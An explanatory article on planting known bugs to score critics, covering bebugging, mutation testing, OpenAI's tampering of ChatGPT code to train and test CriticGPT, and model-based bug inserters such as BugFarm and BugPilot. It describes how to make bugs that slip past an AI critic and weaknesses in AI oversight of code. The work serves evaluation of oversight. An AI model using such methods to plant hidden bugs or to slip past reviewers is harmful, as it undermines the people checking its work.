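# Planted bugs and errors as ground truth for scoring critics

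## Why plant errors in order to score a critic?

A critic is a person or model that reads a piece of work, such as a program, a mathematical solution or a scientific paper, and reports what is wrong with it. The report, called a critique, usually consists of several comments, each tied to a passage of the work. Software teams rely on critics to review code before release, and AI companies use them to help people check what a language model has written. Anyone who relies on a critic needs to know how much it misses. One way to find out, about as old as software engineering, is to put errors into the work on purpose, record them, and count how many the critic reports.

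The short Python function below should compute the average delay of a day's trains. The line in triple quotation marks describes the intended behaviour.

```python
def average_delay(trips):
    """Mean delay in minutes of the trips that ran; None if none ran."""
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for trip in trips:
        if trip.cancelled:
            continue
        total += trip.arrived - trip.scheduled
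        count += 1
    return total / len(trips) if count else None
```

In the original, the last line divided `total` by `count`. Someone then replaced `count` with `len(trips)`, which also counts cancelled trips. Given one train that arrived ten minutes late and one that never left, the function now returns 5 instead of 10. This is a planted error, a flaw put into the work deliberately, with a record of where and what it is. In code it is also called a planted bug. The inserter, which makes the change, may be a person, a fixed editing rule or a model.

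Suppose two critics read the function. The first writes one comment: the last line divides by all the trips, although the cancelled ones added nothing to the total. The second writes two comments. One warns that the same line will divide by zero if every train was cancelled. This is a false alarm, a reported problem that does not exist, because `count` would be zero and the function would return `None` without dividing. The other comment is that a train arriving three minutes early contributes minus three, which hides part of another train's delay. Whether this is a bug depends on what the railway means by delay. If it is one, it is a natural error, a flaw the programmer made while trying to do the work correctly.

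Recall is the share of known errors that a critic reports. With one known error here, the first critic scores one out of one and the second scores zero, even though the second pointed at the right line. Precision is the share of a critic's reported problems that are real. The first critic's precision is 100%, and the second's is either zero or one half, depending on whether the early trains are a real problem, which someone still has to decide. The planted bug therefore settles recall, at least for that one bug, but leaves precision partly open.

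### The missing denominator

Without a planted bug, the evaluator would need a list of everything wrong with the work. Suppose a program has ten flaws and the evaluator knows of four. A critic correctly reports nine of the ten, including three on the evaluator's list. Scored against that list, the critic has a recall of 75% and, if the other six reports count as false alarms, a precision of 33%. Its true recall is 90% and its true precision is 100%. A much worse critic that reported only the three listed flaws would score 75% for recall and 100% for precision, despite missing seven of the ten flaws.

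Good reviewers can't be relied on to complete the list of errors, because they miss some too. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which presented OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT, re-examined ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, a contractor reviewed it again with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the critic had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they marked only 6% as similarly poor. Part of that gap may come from selection, since the critic had already picked out the answers in the first group. But either figure is enough to show that a reviewer's "flawless" rating doesn't prove the work is free of errors.

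Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope, because different reviewers notice different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work in a software project. It collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about 446 proposed changes and that experts had validated, then ran three AI reviewers on the same changes. The best AI reviewer reproduced 3.9% of the human concerns, and all three together reproduced only 6.9%. Only three concerns appeared on every AI reviewer's list. The scoring was strict, since a match had to raise the same concern in the same direction and support it with a verbatim quotation. Many of the human comments were also about whether a rule should exist, which is more a matter of judgement than of error. Still, an evaluator who treated any one of these reviewers' lists as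 complete would have scored the others very low.

It is also not always possible to tell whether a comment is right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews, some written by AI, of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several were struck that the AI reviewers had opened the papers' code and found problems there, which they did not expect a human referee to do. Such a comment seemed correct to one scientist, who could not be certain without having read all of the code. An obscure claim like this may be the most valuable part of a critique or it may be made up, and checking it can take longer than writing the review did.

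Evaluators disagree about how to score a critic's comments that match nothing on the reference list. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer architecture submissions, used the human reviewers' comments as the reference and counted every unmatched AI comment as a false alarm, between 4 and 54 per paper. Some of these were presumably real weaknesses that the humans had overlooked, and the method cannot credit them. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of code review, did not report precision, because its reference findings came from the defects that a known-good patch repairs and a comment outside that set might still be valid. The second choice seems sounder, but it does not penalize a critic that makes thirty bad comments along with one good one.

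McAleese and colleagues give reasons not to rely on people's ratings of critiques in place of a list of known errors. Style sways such ratings, and raters may fail to notice an important problem that a critique leaves out. A critic can also look strong on usefulness while missing most of the known defects. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review code, comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful 78.0% of the time, but the product detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

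When an error is already known, a rater can judge whether a critique describes that error instead of judging whether the critique is good in general. The rater can do this without having found the error independently. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors comparing critiques agreed with one another more when they had a description of a reference bug.

Critics can also be scored on known errors that occurred naturally. *CR-Bench-v2* uses natural defects, one per code change, taken from the public repositories and fixes behind SWE-Bench, a widely used set of software repair tasks. The best systems find about a third of them. Using natural defects avoids any doubt about whether the errors are realistic, but a public bug and its fix may have been in a model's training data, which would inflate the model's score. A collection of bugs that people have already found also leaves out the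 kinds that people miss. Planting avoids both problems, because the inserter can put a new error into work that no model has been trained on and make it as subtle as the test requires. Planting also guarantees that there is an error to find. Many answers from a good model contain no severe flaw, and when a critic reports nothing about them, we learn very little about the critic.

Planted errors give the evaluator a narrow measurement. If the inserter plants one error, the critic is scored out of one, on whether it found that error. The score doesn't count any natural errors in the same work.

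### From radar screens to mutants

The practice has a precedent in radar surveillance. During the Second World War, British airborne observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips that marked German submarines, and missed more of them the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on sustained attention, recounts how the Royal Air Force asked for help and how a researcher named Mackworth reproduced the decline in the laboratory with a simulated display. Detection fell by about 10% within half an hour. Later experiments found that people detect a larger share of signals when signals are more frequent. Operators of surveillance systems applied this finding by adding artificial targets to the screen, which kept the watcher alert. Because the system controlled these targets, it could also calculate what share of them the watcher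 noticed.

In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971, though some accounts say 1970), Gerald Weinberg applied the idea to software and called it "bebugging". He imagined a system that would insert random errors into a program under test and keep a record of them hidden from the programmer. The rate at which the programmer found these known errors would give an estimate of the rate at which he was removing the unknown ones. Weinberg was mainly interested in the programmer, who might be less overconfident if he knew the program contained errors he had not put there. Harlan Mills of IBM soon used seeded errors to estimate how many undiscovered errors remained in the program.

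A second line of work began in the same year. According to Offutt and Untch's *Mutation 2000*, Richard Lipton proposed what became mutation testing in a 1971 class term paper, and the paper usually cited as its foundation, by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, followed in 1978. Mutation testing evaluates a test suite, the collection of inputs and expected outputs that programmers use to check their code. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change made by a fixed rule, such as turning `<` into `<=` or deleting a statement. The tool runs the tests on the original and on every mutant, and a test "kills" a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's. A test suite that leaves many mutants alive would probably also miss similar mistakes made by programmers.

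In the train function, a test with two trains that both ran gets the same answer from the original and the altered version, because `count` and `len(trips)` are equal, so the mutant survives. A test that includes a late train and a cancelled one kills the mutant. Checking whether the two outputs match requires no interpretation. But a critic's output is prose, so a person or a model has to judge whether a comment describes the planted error.

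Mutation testing also illustrates how little anyone knows about the flaws in ordinary work. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, demonstrates the technique on a program of a few dozen lines that converts line endings between operating systems. One of the authors used the program regularly, and they believed it to be correct. They expected a test file with mixed line endings to kill one mutant, a copy of the program with a planted error. The test did not kill it, because the original program had a natural error, unknown to them, that made it fail on that file in exactly the same way.

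### What the method takes for granted

A score on planted errors is meaningful only if each planted change really introduces an error. If the train function had no check for cancelled trips, `count` would always equal `len(trips)`, and the same edit to the last line would not affect the result. An edited copy that behaves exactly like the original contains no new bug, and testers call it an equivalent mutant. *Fault-Based Testing* includes an example program in which replacing `>=` with `==` in a check on line length makes no difference for any input. No general procedure can identify all equivalent mutants, and people who sort mutants by hand sometimes label equivalent ones as bugs and vice versa.

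A critic is right to say nothing about a harmless change, but a careless count would mark its silence as a missed error. To avoid this, *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark that injects bugs into machine-learning code, measures the effect of each change in isolation. It then records the change as damaging, as a decoy with no effect, or as an improvement.

The other requirement, which is harder to check, is that a critic's success at finding planted errors must be evidence of how well it finds others. *Fault-Based Testing* compares the problem to counting fish in a lake that holds two species, chub and trout. Wardens can tag some chub, release them, and estimate the chub population from the share of tagged fish in later catches. They cannot estimate the number of trout that way unless trout are as easy to catch as chub. Planted errors correspond to the chub and natural errors to the trout. Wardens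 could tag some trout instead, but testers cannot do the same with natural errors, because a natural error that someone has found is no longer undiscovered.

Weinberg conceded at the outset that nobody can imitate a real bug as well as a radar system can imitate an aircraft. Planted errors can be easier or harder to find than real ones. Catching an error so crude that almost any test exposes it is no evidence that a critic can catch subtle ones. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted were harder for people to catch than the natural bugs in the comparison set, and more severe on average. The frequency of errors also matters, at least for human critics. If people detect more signals when signals are common, a reviewer who knows that most items in a test contain an error may do better there than in everyday work. *Fault-Based Testing* warns against designing tests around the seeded faults,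 comparing this to fishing with a lure that attracts chub in particular, where the catch is not a reliable sample of the whole fish population. A critic trained on one inserter's errors and then scored on more errors from the same inserter has much the same problem.

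## How did OpenAI use planted bugs to train and test CriticGPT?

OpenAI planted errors in summaries before it planted them in code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticize short summaries of one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary of a story's setting describes a medieval kingdom, and a helpful critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game. The models learned by imitating critiques that contractors had written. The researchers then tested whether people found more flaws in summaries when they could see the models' critiques.

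### Misleading summaries with a recorded flaw

People wrote about 50% more critiques with help, but that increase alone didn't prove the help was good. Reviewers with help saw eight model-written critiques next to the summary and could adopt any of them with a click, so some of the extra critiques might have been plausible complaints about summaries that were fine. To rule this out, Saunders and colleagues needed flaws they knew were real.

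The contractor who wrote an honest summary also wrote a misleading one, which had to be clearly wrong but take a reader a long time to recognize as wrong. It might contradict a hard-to-find detail in the text or leave out something important that a reader would easily overlook. The contractor then wrote a critique describing the intended flaw, usually just one.

Each question in the experiment had a misleading summary, an honest one and one written by a model. One contractor reviewed each summary with help and another reviewed it without, so each question needed six reviewers. None of them had seen the text before, and they could take as long as they liked. The writer of the misleading summary then checked whether the reviewers had found the intended flaw. Reviewers with help found it 45% of the time and reviewers without help 27% of the time, and each figure had a standard error of five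 points. If those errors are independent, the 18-point gap is about two and a half times its own standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each critique was valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques written with help and 73% of those written without it, which suggests that the reviewers were not adopting bad suggestions indiscriminately. The evidence is much weaker for flaws that nobody had planted. Reviewers with help found 0.24 valid critiques per summary beyond the intended one, compared with 0.18 without it, and the uncertainty on each figure is about as large as the difference.

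This experiment scored a person and a critic working together, and the pair missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also not very demanding. OpenAI acknowledged in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary.

### Tampering with ChatGPT's code

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code, where a thorough review takes longer and needs more expertise. They wanted to help the people whose ratings train ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. If the raters overlook a bug, training can reward buggy code.

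Almost all the material came from ChatGPT's training pipeline. OpenAI selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. The answers averaged between 300 and 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The contractors came from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

A contractor began by editing a bug into the code, which OpenAI calls tampering. McAleese and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should return `n` separate empty lists:

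```python
# ChatGPT's version
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# After tampering
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

For `n = 3`, both versions return a list that prints as `[[], [], []]`, so both would pass a test that only checks the returned value. But the altered version creates a single inner list and refers to it three times, so an item added to the first list also appears in the other two.

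The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it in code review, explaining in this case that editing any one of the lists changes them all. This description later served as the answer key and was also an example of a good critique.

The contractor then ran an existing language model critic on the altered code and confirmed that it missed the bug in at least one of three samples. If the critic kept finding the bug, the contractor had to introduce a trickier one. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, which was also lenient. A critic that finds a certain bug 80% of the time, independently in each sample, has a 49% chance of missing it at least once in three samples. For a bug it finds half the time, the chance is 88%. The filter therefore mostly removed bugs that the critic almost always found. Even so, McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler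 for both the critics and the research team.

OpenAI collected the data over several months and twice replaced the critic used to filter the bugs. Many of the training bugs had got past ChatGPT, and many had got past an early version of CriticGPT. The held-out bugs came from the same process, which complicates any comparison on them. ChatGPT will tend to do worse on bugs it has already missed than on tampered code in general. Bugs didn't have to get past a human reviewer to enter the set, so the filter probably made the test harder for models than for people. It could also favor either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, depending on how many of the test bugs each had screened.

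### From ratings to a trained critic

After inserting the bugs, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one consisting of the contractor's own bug description. The contractor answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7. One question was whether the critique pointed out the particular problem the contractor had described, with 1 meaning "definitely missed", 4 "I'm unsure" and 7 "definitely included". This rating, which McAleese and colleagues call critique-bug inclusion, measures recall on planted bugs. If the code contained several planted bugs, the contractor rated each separately.

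The remaining questions were whether the critique missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick (a trivial complaint), whether it contained a false alarm, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the other three. In the example above, a critique that explains the shared list would get a 7 for inclusion, while one that only objects to the function name `n_lists` would get a 1 and count as containing a nitpick. Contractors also had to explain their ratings, and a more experienced colleague reviewed a sample of the tasks, a median of 14% per contractor.

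Contractors rated their own critiques alongside the models' and scored their own higher than independent raters would, though they occasionally preferred a model's critique. In the evaluations, however, nobody rated a critique they had written.

OpenAI used the ratings mainly to compare critiques of the same code. If one critique got a 2 for some quality and another got a 1, the first won that comparison, even though both ratings were low. Raters were more consistent about which of two critiques was better than about what a 2 meant from one task to the next.

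OpenAI next trained a reward model to predict how contractors would rank critiques overall, not just whether a critique included the planted bug. The planted bugs influenced training by helping contractors see which critiques deserved a high rank, but contractors also ranked for concision and general usefulness. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the study started from the same GPT-4-family checkpoint, but CriticGPT received less fine-tuning compute. The large majority of CriticGPT's training data was tampered code, with some unmodified code.

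Reinforcement learning alone produced a rather conservative critic, whose comments were more often right but which left more problems out. OpenAI countered this with a search at the time of use. For each piece of code, the search program forced the critic to quote passages and comment on them, drew 28 samples in all, and chose among them by this score:

score = reward + length modifier × number of quoted passages

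Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a critique that comments on two passages and 0.7 to one that comments on four. A length modifier of 0.1 per passage raises the scores to 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique ranks higher. A modifier of 0.2 raises them to 1.4 and 1.5, so the longer one does. OpenAI could therefore get longer or shorter critiques by changing the modifier, without retraining the critic. It tried four settings, and most of the reported results for CriticGPT use one that produced comments on an average of four passages.

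The setting affects any catch rate, because a critic that makes more claims is more likely to name the planted bug. Throughout the project, McAleese and colleagues found that models that raised more false alarms also tended to catch more bugs. More recently, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit code, reports a false-alarm rate with every recall figure.

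### Results on inserted and detected bugs

OpenAI tested its critics on two sets of known bugs, inserted and detected. The inserted bugs were added by tampering with code. The detected bugs were natural errors in ChatGPT's code, taken from answers that a rater had scored low and in which the rater had pointed out a clear problem.

To get a human baseline, contractors reviewed the code and wrote critiques. They could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each answer. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT, which was only prompted to write a critique, and both caught far more than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues showed these catch rates in a bar chart without giving the percentages. In an appendix chart of the same measure, the model critics are near the 70% and 80% marks.

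The researchers read the human critiques to find out why people did so badly. They thought the main reason was that people made fewer comments, followed by gaps in knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, and then the difficulty of some of the bugs. They also thought that some people could surely have beaten the models. The result therefore applies to the contractors OpenAI employed to check ChatGPT's code, which was the relevant comparison for its purposes, but is weak evidence about the best human reviewers.

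OpenAI trained critics with pre-training compute ranging from about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's to the full amount, and larger models missed fewer inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues extended the trend for ChatGPT and estimated that it would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match CriticGPT's performance without the search. They call the extrapolation naive, since it goes well past the largest model they measured. The estimate also applies only to inserted bugs, and CriticGPT had trained on thousands of critiques of code from the same tampering process, so its advantage over ChatGPT could be much smaller on other bugs.

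On detected bugs, the main published figures are preferences, meaning how often raters thought one critique better than another overall.

| Test bugs | Critiques compared | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted | CriticGPT and unaided person | more than 80% |
| Detected | CriticGPT and unaided person | 62.8% |
| Detected | Person helped by CriticGPT and unaided person | 60.4% |
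| Detected | CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The interval around the 62.8%, 60.5% to 65.1%, has a confidence level of only 69%. A conventional 95% interval would be about twice as wide, roughly 58% to 67%, which is still clearly above an even split. OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reported that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases. The 63% in the research paper's abstract is a different figure, which compares CriticGPT with people.

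The 63% preference for CriticGPT reflects raters' combined judgment of accuracy, completeness, concision and style, so it doesn't measure what share of bugs CriticGPT caught or how often it caught more than people did. This also makes the fall from more than 80% on inserted bugs to 63% on detected ones hard to interpret. People may have written better critiques of the detected bugs because those were easier to spot, and CriticGPT may have done worse on them because it had trained mostly on inserted bugs. Both probably contributed, but the preferences don't show how much each did.

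CriticGPT also raised more false alarms and nitpicks than people did, but fewer than ChatGPT. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false alarms.

### How well the planted bugs served

McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that the distribution of their inserted bugs was "quite different" from that of natural model errors. The inserted bugs were more severe and also seem to have been harder for people to critique, because raters judged human critiques of them comprehensive less often than human critiques of detected bugs. Some of this difference must come from how OpenAI chose the detected bugs, since a person had already caught all of them.

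The planted bugs made the ratings more reliable. Contractors agreed far more about whether a critique included the reference bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Their overall preferences between critiques were also more consistent on tampered code than on poorly rated answers from ChatGPT's ordinary training data, which came without careful descriptions of the bugs. The bugs themselves also differed between the two groups, so the descriptions may not explain all of the improvement.

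OpenAI also tested whether tampering was necessary by training critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse, on detected bugs as well as inserted ones. This is the best evidence in the study that planted bugs taught the critic something useful about natural errors, because a critic that had learned only the contractors' habits should have lost its advantage on detected bugs. The evidence is weaker because GPT-4 did the scoring in place of human raters, and because the experiment doesn't show why the critics did worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters disagreed more without reference bugs, which made the reward model worse. But many unmodified answers contain no severe bug, so these critics also had fewer serious errors to learn from. Training on natural bugs with good descriptions would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

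Training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare in the tampered code. Contractors trying to slip bugs past a critic favour certain tricks, and a critic trained on the results gains little by mentioning other errors. For most of the project, OpenAI judged its critics mainly by how many inserted bugs they caught, which on its own would have shown steady progress and hidden this problem. When the researchers compared this measure with the rate of comprehensive critiques on detected bugs, they found that CriticGPT without the search had improved on ChatGPT more for inserted bugs than for detected ones.

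On detected bugs, this version of CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than the production version of ChatGPT, which had much more training. The researchers also trained a ChatGPT variant with a budget closer to CriticGPT's, and CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than that variant on detected bugs. Adding the search made critiques more comprehensive on both kinds of bug. So CriticGPT generalized from planted to natural errors, but less well than its scores on planted errors would suggest.

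Another concern was that tampering might leave traces, such as an odd change of style, that a model could detect without understanding the bug. To test this, OpenAI trained classifiers to tell tampered code from good code. Small models did poorly and accuracy improved smoothly with size, which makes a simple trace unlikely. The result doesn't show whether the larger classifiers detected the bugs or the contractors' editing, since either would improve accuracy. The experiment also doesn't establish that tampered code resembles naturally buggy code. Testing that would require a classifier trained to tell those two apart.

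OpenAI also hoped the classifiers would show how many flaws a critic might recognize but fail to report. In the earlier work on summaries, Saunders and colleagues had found that their models were better at recognizing a flawed answer than at explaining what was wrong with it, and the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. But on code, in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier was not enough to bring out all the information a model has about a piece of code.

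OpenAI's most discouraging result came from competition programming, where tests show whether a solution works. OpenAI had ChatGPT attempt hard problems many times and collected pairs of solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. Some of them also saw critiques of both solutions, but this made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly.

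This experiment was in some respects a better test than either set of known bugs, because the errors were natural, nobody had selected them for being easy to notice, and the tests settled which solution was right. It was also much harder. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution, while the critic, an early version without the search, got one attempt at each critique. McAleese and colleagues think this imbalance explains the failure. They may be right, but the failure could also mean that critics that do well on planted bugs are much weaker on subtle natural ones.

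Tampering also limited the kinds of bug that CriticGPT was given. A contractor who has to describe a bug in a review comment will tend to plant one that can be described briefly. OpenAI noted in its announcement that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer, whereas its work had focused on errors that a critic can point out in one place. The code was also short, with no other files to consult. For future work, the researchers proposed training models to insert the bugs, which might make the bugs more like the errors that models make naturally.

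### OpenAI's code reviewers since CriticGPT

CriticGPT is now out of date. It was a GPT-4 model that read one short block of code at a time, while OpenAI's newer reviewers can search a whole project and run its code. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into the work of its human raters. Eighteen months later, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) described a reviewer that OpenAI had trained as part of its coding model, GPT-5-Codex. Maja Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, and her colleagues write that the earlier research shaped the new methods, but that CriticGPT itself was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

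CriticGPT's developers mostly tracked how many bugs it caught, while Trębacz and colleagues later put precision first, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They express the value of a comment as the chance that it is correct times what it would save, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage a false alarm does. If catching a real bug saves an hour, checking the comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm does twenty minutes' worth of damage, then a comment with a 50% chance of being right is worth ten minutes. A comment with a 30% chance loses six minutes on balance and should be left out. A test that rewards only the discovery of planted bugs would still give the reviewer a point for the second comment whenever it happened to be right.

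Trębacz and colleagues describe testing the reviewer on real code changes, and they mention no planted bugs. People judged its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. To measure recall, the team used problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. These errors occurred naturally but have reliable descriptions, which were much of the reason for tampering. However, the list includes only problems the earlier model could find, and the team acknowledges that a person still has to check anything new that a reviewer reports. The reviewer also recovered more of the known problems in code written by people than in code written by Codex.

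OpenAI also had evidence from the reviewer's use in practice. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI, and in a talk with the same title as the paper, Trębacz (2025) said it covered 100% of the company's internal changes. Within OpenAI, code authors made changes in response to 52.7% of its comments. This rate is a rough measure of precision, since people sometimes act on bad comments and ignore good ones. It doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out problems the reviewer failed to comment on.

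OpenAI later used planted vulnerabilities to test Aardvark, a GPT-5 agent that looks for security flaws. It announced the agent in October 2025, and Aardvark has since become Codex Security. *Introducing Aardvark* reports that the agent identified 92% of "known and synthetically-introduced vulnerabilities" in a set of test repositories. OpenAI did not give separate rates for the known and planted vulnerabilities or explain who or what had inserted the planted ones, so the 92% can't be compared with CriticGPT's results or used to tell whether planted vulnerabilities were easier to find. The announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate either. Unlike CriticGPT, Aardvark tries to trigger each suspected vulnerability in an isolated copy of the software before reporting it.

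## How do errors planted by people, rules and models differ?

An evaluator who plants errors has to decide who or what will make them. A person can do it, or a fixed rule, or a model, and there are several ways to use a model. To compare them, take the train function in its correct form:

```python
def average_delay(trips):
    """Mean delay in minutes of the trips that ran; None if none ran."""
    total = 0
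    count = 0
    for trip in trips:
        if trip.cancelled:
            continue
        total += trip.arrived - trip.scheduled
        count += 1
    return total / count if count else None
```

Each row of the table shows the same original with an error planted by a different method. The edits are invented, but they show the kind of change each method can produce.

| Inserter | Change | Effect |
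|---|---|---|
| Person | Divides by `len(trips)` instead of `count` | Cancelled trains pull the average towards zero |
| Fixed rule | Replaces `continue` with `break` | Trains listed after the first cancellation don't count |
| Prompted model | Skips any train with `arrived == scheduled`, adding the comment "nothing to add" | One punctual train and one that is ten minutes late average 10 minutes instead of 5 |
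| Model fine-tuned on human mistakes | Ends with `return total / max(count, 1)` | A day with no trains gets an average delay of 0 instead of `None` |
| Agent told to plant a bug | In another file, makes the routine that prints the most delayed train also remove it from `trips` | The average is too low if that routine runs first |
| Agent adding a feature | Records partial cancellations by changing `cancelled` from true or false to "no", "partly" or "fully" | Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the function skips every train and returns `None` |

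Neither agent edits `average_delay` itself. A critic that reads only this function would correctly report nothing in either case, because the fault is in another file.

### Edits by people and by fixed rules

A person who edits code can use what they know about its purpose, in this case that the list includes cancelled trains. They can also describe the bug afterwards, as OpenAI's contractors did.

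A mutation tool works without such knowledge and applies its rules wherever they fit. In the train function it might turn the minus sign into a plus, which gives absurd delays that almost any test or reader would catch. Replacing `continue` with `break` is much subtler, because it changes the result only when a train that ran comes after a cancelled one. Replacing `if count` with `if count > 0` gives an equivalent mutant. The tool makes all three changes in the same way, so the evaluator has to sort them afterwards.

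### Prompted models

The simplest way to plant bugs with a model is to give it correct code and ask for a bug, but early results were often poor. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) examined DebugBench, a collection of buggy programs that GPT-4 had made from correct ones. Some variable values mentioned the bug, some comments pointed straight at it, and 832 of the 1,414 Python programs were not valid Python. In their own first trials, mostly with small open models, Szalontai and colleagues often got very obvious errors. A critic could do well on such programs by looking for odd names and broken syntax.

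An evaluator can get more control by choosing where the bug goes before prompting the model. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with a tool called BugFarm. In the kind of neural network behind language models, attention weights set how much each token influences the way the network processes the others. BugFarm finds the tokens in a piece of Java code that receive the least attention and selects the statements with the highest proportion of them. It then asks GPT-3.5 for up to three bugs that change only those statements. It discards answers that are not valid code or in which the altered statements are no longer among the least attended. A bug detector built on a similar network should then struggle to tell the altered code from the original.

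Ibrahimzada and colleagues compared BugFarm with two other tools, both based on trained models. LEAM learned from real bugs how to alter code, and μBERT hides one piece of the code and has a small language model fill the gap. An automatic repair program fixed 28% of BugFarm's bugs, 36% of LEAM's and 49% of μBERT's. BugFarm's bugs may have been harder to fix partly because it changed more statements per bug (3.2 on average, against 2.7 for LEAM and 2.0 for μBERT).

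The evidence that BugFarm's bugs are harder to detect is less convincing. Detectors trained on bugs from one rival tool missed BugFarm's bugs more often than the other rival's, in one case 59% of the time against 42%. But for detectors trained on real bugs, the gap between BugFarm and μBERT was small, and these detectors did little better than guessing, with accuracy of 49% to 58% on test sets that were half buggy and half correct. Ibrahimzada and colleagues don't claim that BugFarm's bugs are harder to find by ordinary testing. But when 97 participants labelled mutants that had survived the projects' tests as buggy or harmless, they rated BugFarm's the hardest to decide.

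### A model trained on human mistakes

Szalontai and colleagues tried to get more natural bugs by training a model on mistakes people had made. They used Project CodeNet, which holds almost 14 million submissions to programming problems, each marked as accepted or rejected. For each user and problem, they looked for an accepted program and a similar one that gave wrong answers. They then trained an open 13-billion-parameter model to produce the mistake from the correct program.

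The model does not write out the whole faulty program. It writes a diff, the format programmers use to show a change, with a minus sign before each deleted line and a plus sign before each added one:

```diff
-    return total / count if count else None
+    return total / max(count, 1)
```

The format solved the problem of models returning the program unchanged, which had happened often when the researchers trained them to write out the complete altered program.

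To keep the training examples clean, Szalontai and colleagues left out large changes, changes that involved imports, and changes in which the deleted and added text was less than 60% or more than 80% alike. The two lines above are about two-thirds alike, so they would have passed. But changing `<` to `<=` leaves a line well over 80% the same, so the filter removed one of the most common programming mistakes whenever it was the only change. They acknowledge that they chose the thresholds by intuition and didn't test others. The model therefore learned a selection of human mistakes, all made by people solving set problems, which is a rather different activity from maintaining a large program.

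The finished inserter produced ten changes for each of 3,438 correct programs. About 37% remained after checks removed duplicates, invalid code, unchanged programs, heavily altered programs and any that still passed every test. The resulting benchmark, MegaBugFix, contains 12,629 buggy programs. The median correct program has 11 lines and the median change affects three, counting a replaced line as one deletion and one addition. Most of the bugs make the program return a wrong answer rather than crash.

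Thirteen open-weight models generally repaired a smaller share of these bugs than of those in established benchmarks. Szalontai and colleagues think this is mainly because the inserter had learned from real, more complex bugs, though they also mention the larger and more varied set of programs. Prompting a model to break the same 3,438 programs would have helped to separate the two explanations, but they didn't do this. They also didn't try training an inserter with reinforcement learning.

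### Intended and accidental bugs

The methods so far mostly alter one short piece of code. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools for reading and editing files and running commands. It can plant a bug that depends on several parts of a project, and it can also break something by accident. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared deliberate and accidental bugs by giving an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 two jobs in the same collection of 128 Python projects.

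In the first job, called BugInstruct, the agent had to plant a subtle bug, one that careful reading would not reliably reveal and that a programmer would need a debugger to find. The prompt included suggestions for several kinds of bug, mostly involving data that different parts of a program share and modify. The bug had to make at least one existing test fail, and the agent was told not to leave comments pointing to it.

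In the second job, FeatAdd, the prompt didn't mention bugs. The agent had to think of a useful new feature and add it without breaking anything, making related changes in at least two files. If an existing test failed afterwards, the altered project went into the collection. Otherwise, the agent had to keep changing the code until one failed. A model then wrote a bug report from the output of the failed tests.

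The FeatAdd bugs are planted only in a loose sense. The agent was trying to do the work correctly, so these are a model's natural errors, made under controlled conditions. Their answer key is also less complete, because an inserter that plants a bug on purpose can record the altered line, while the FeatAdd evaluator has a failing test and several hundred new lines, any of which might be responsible.

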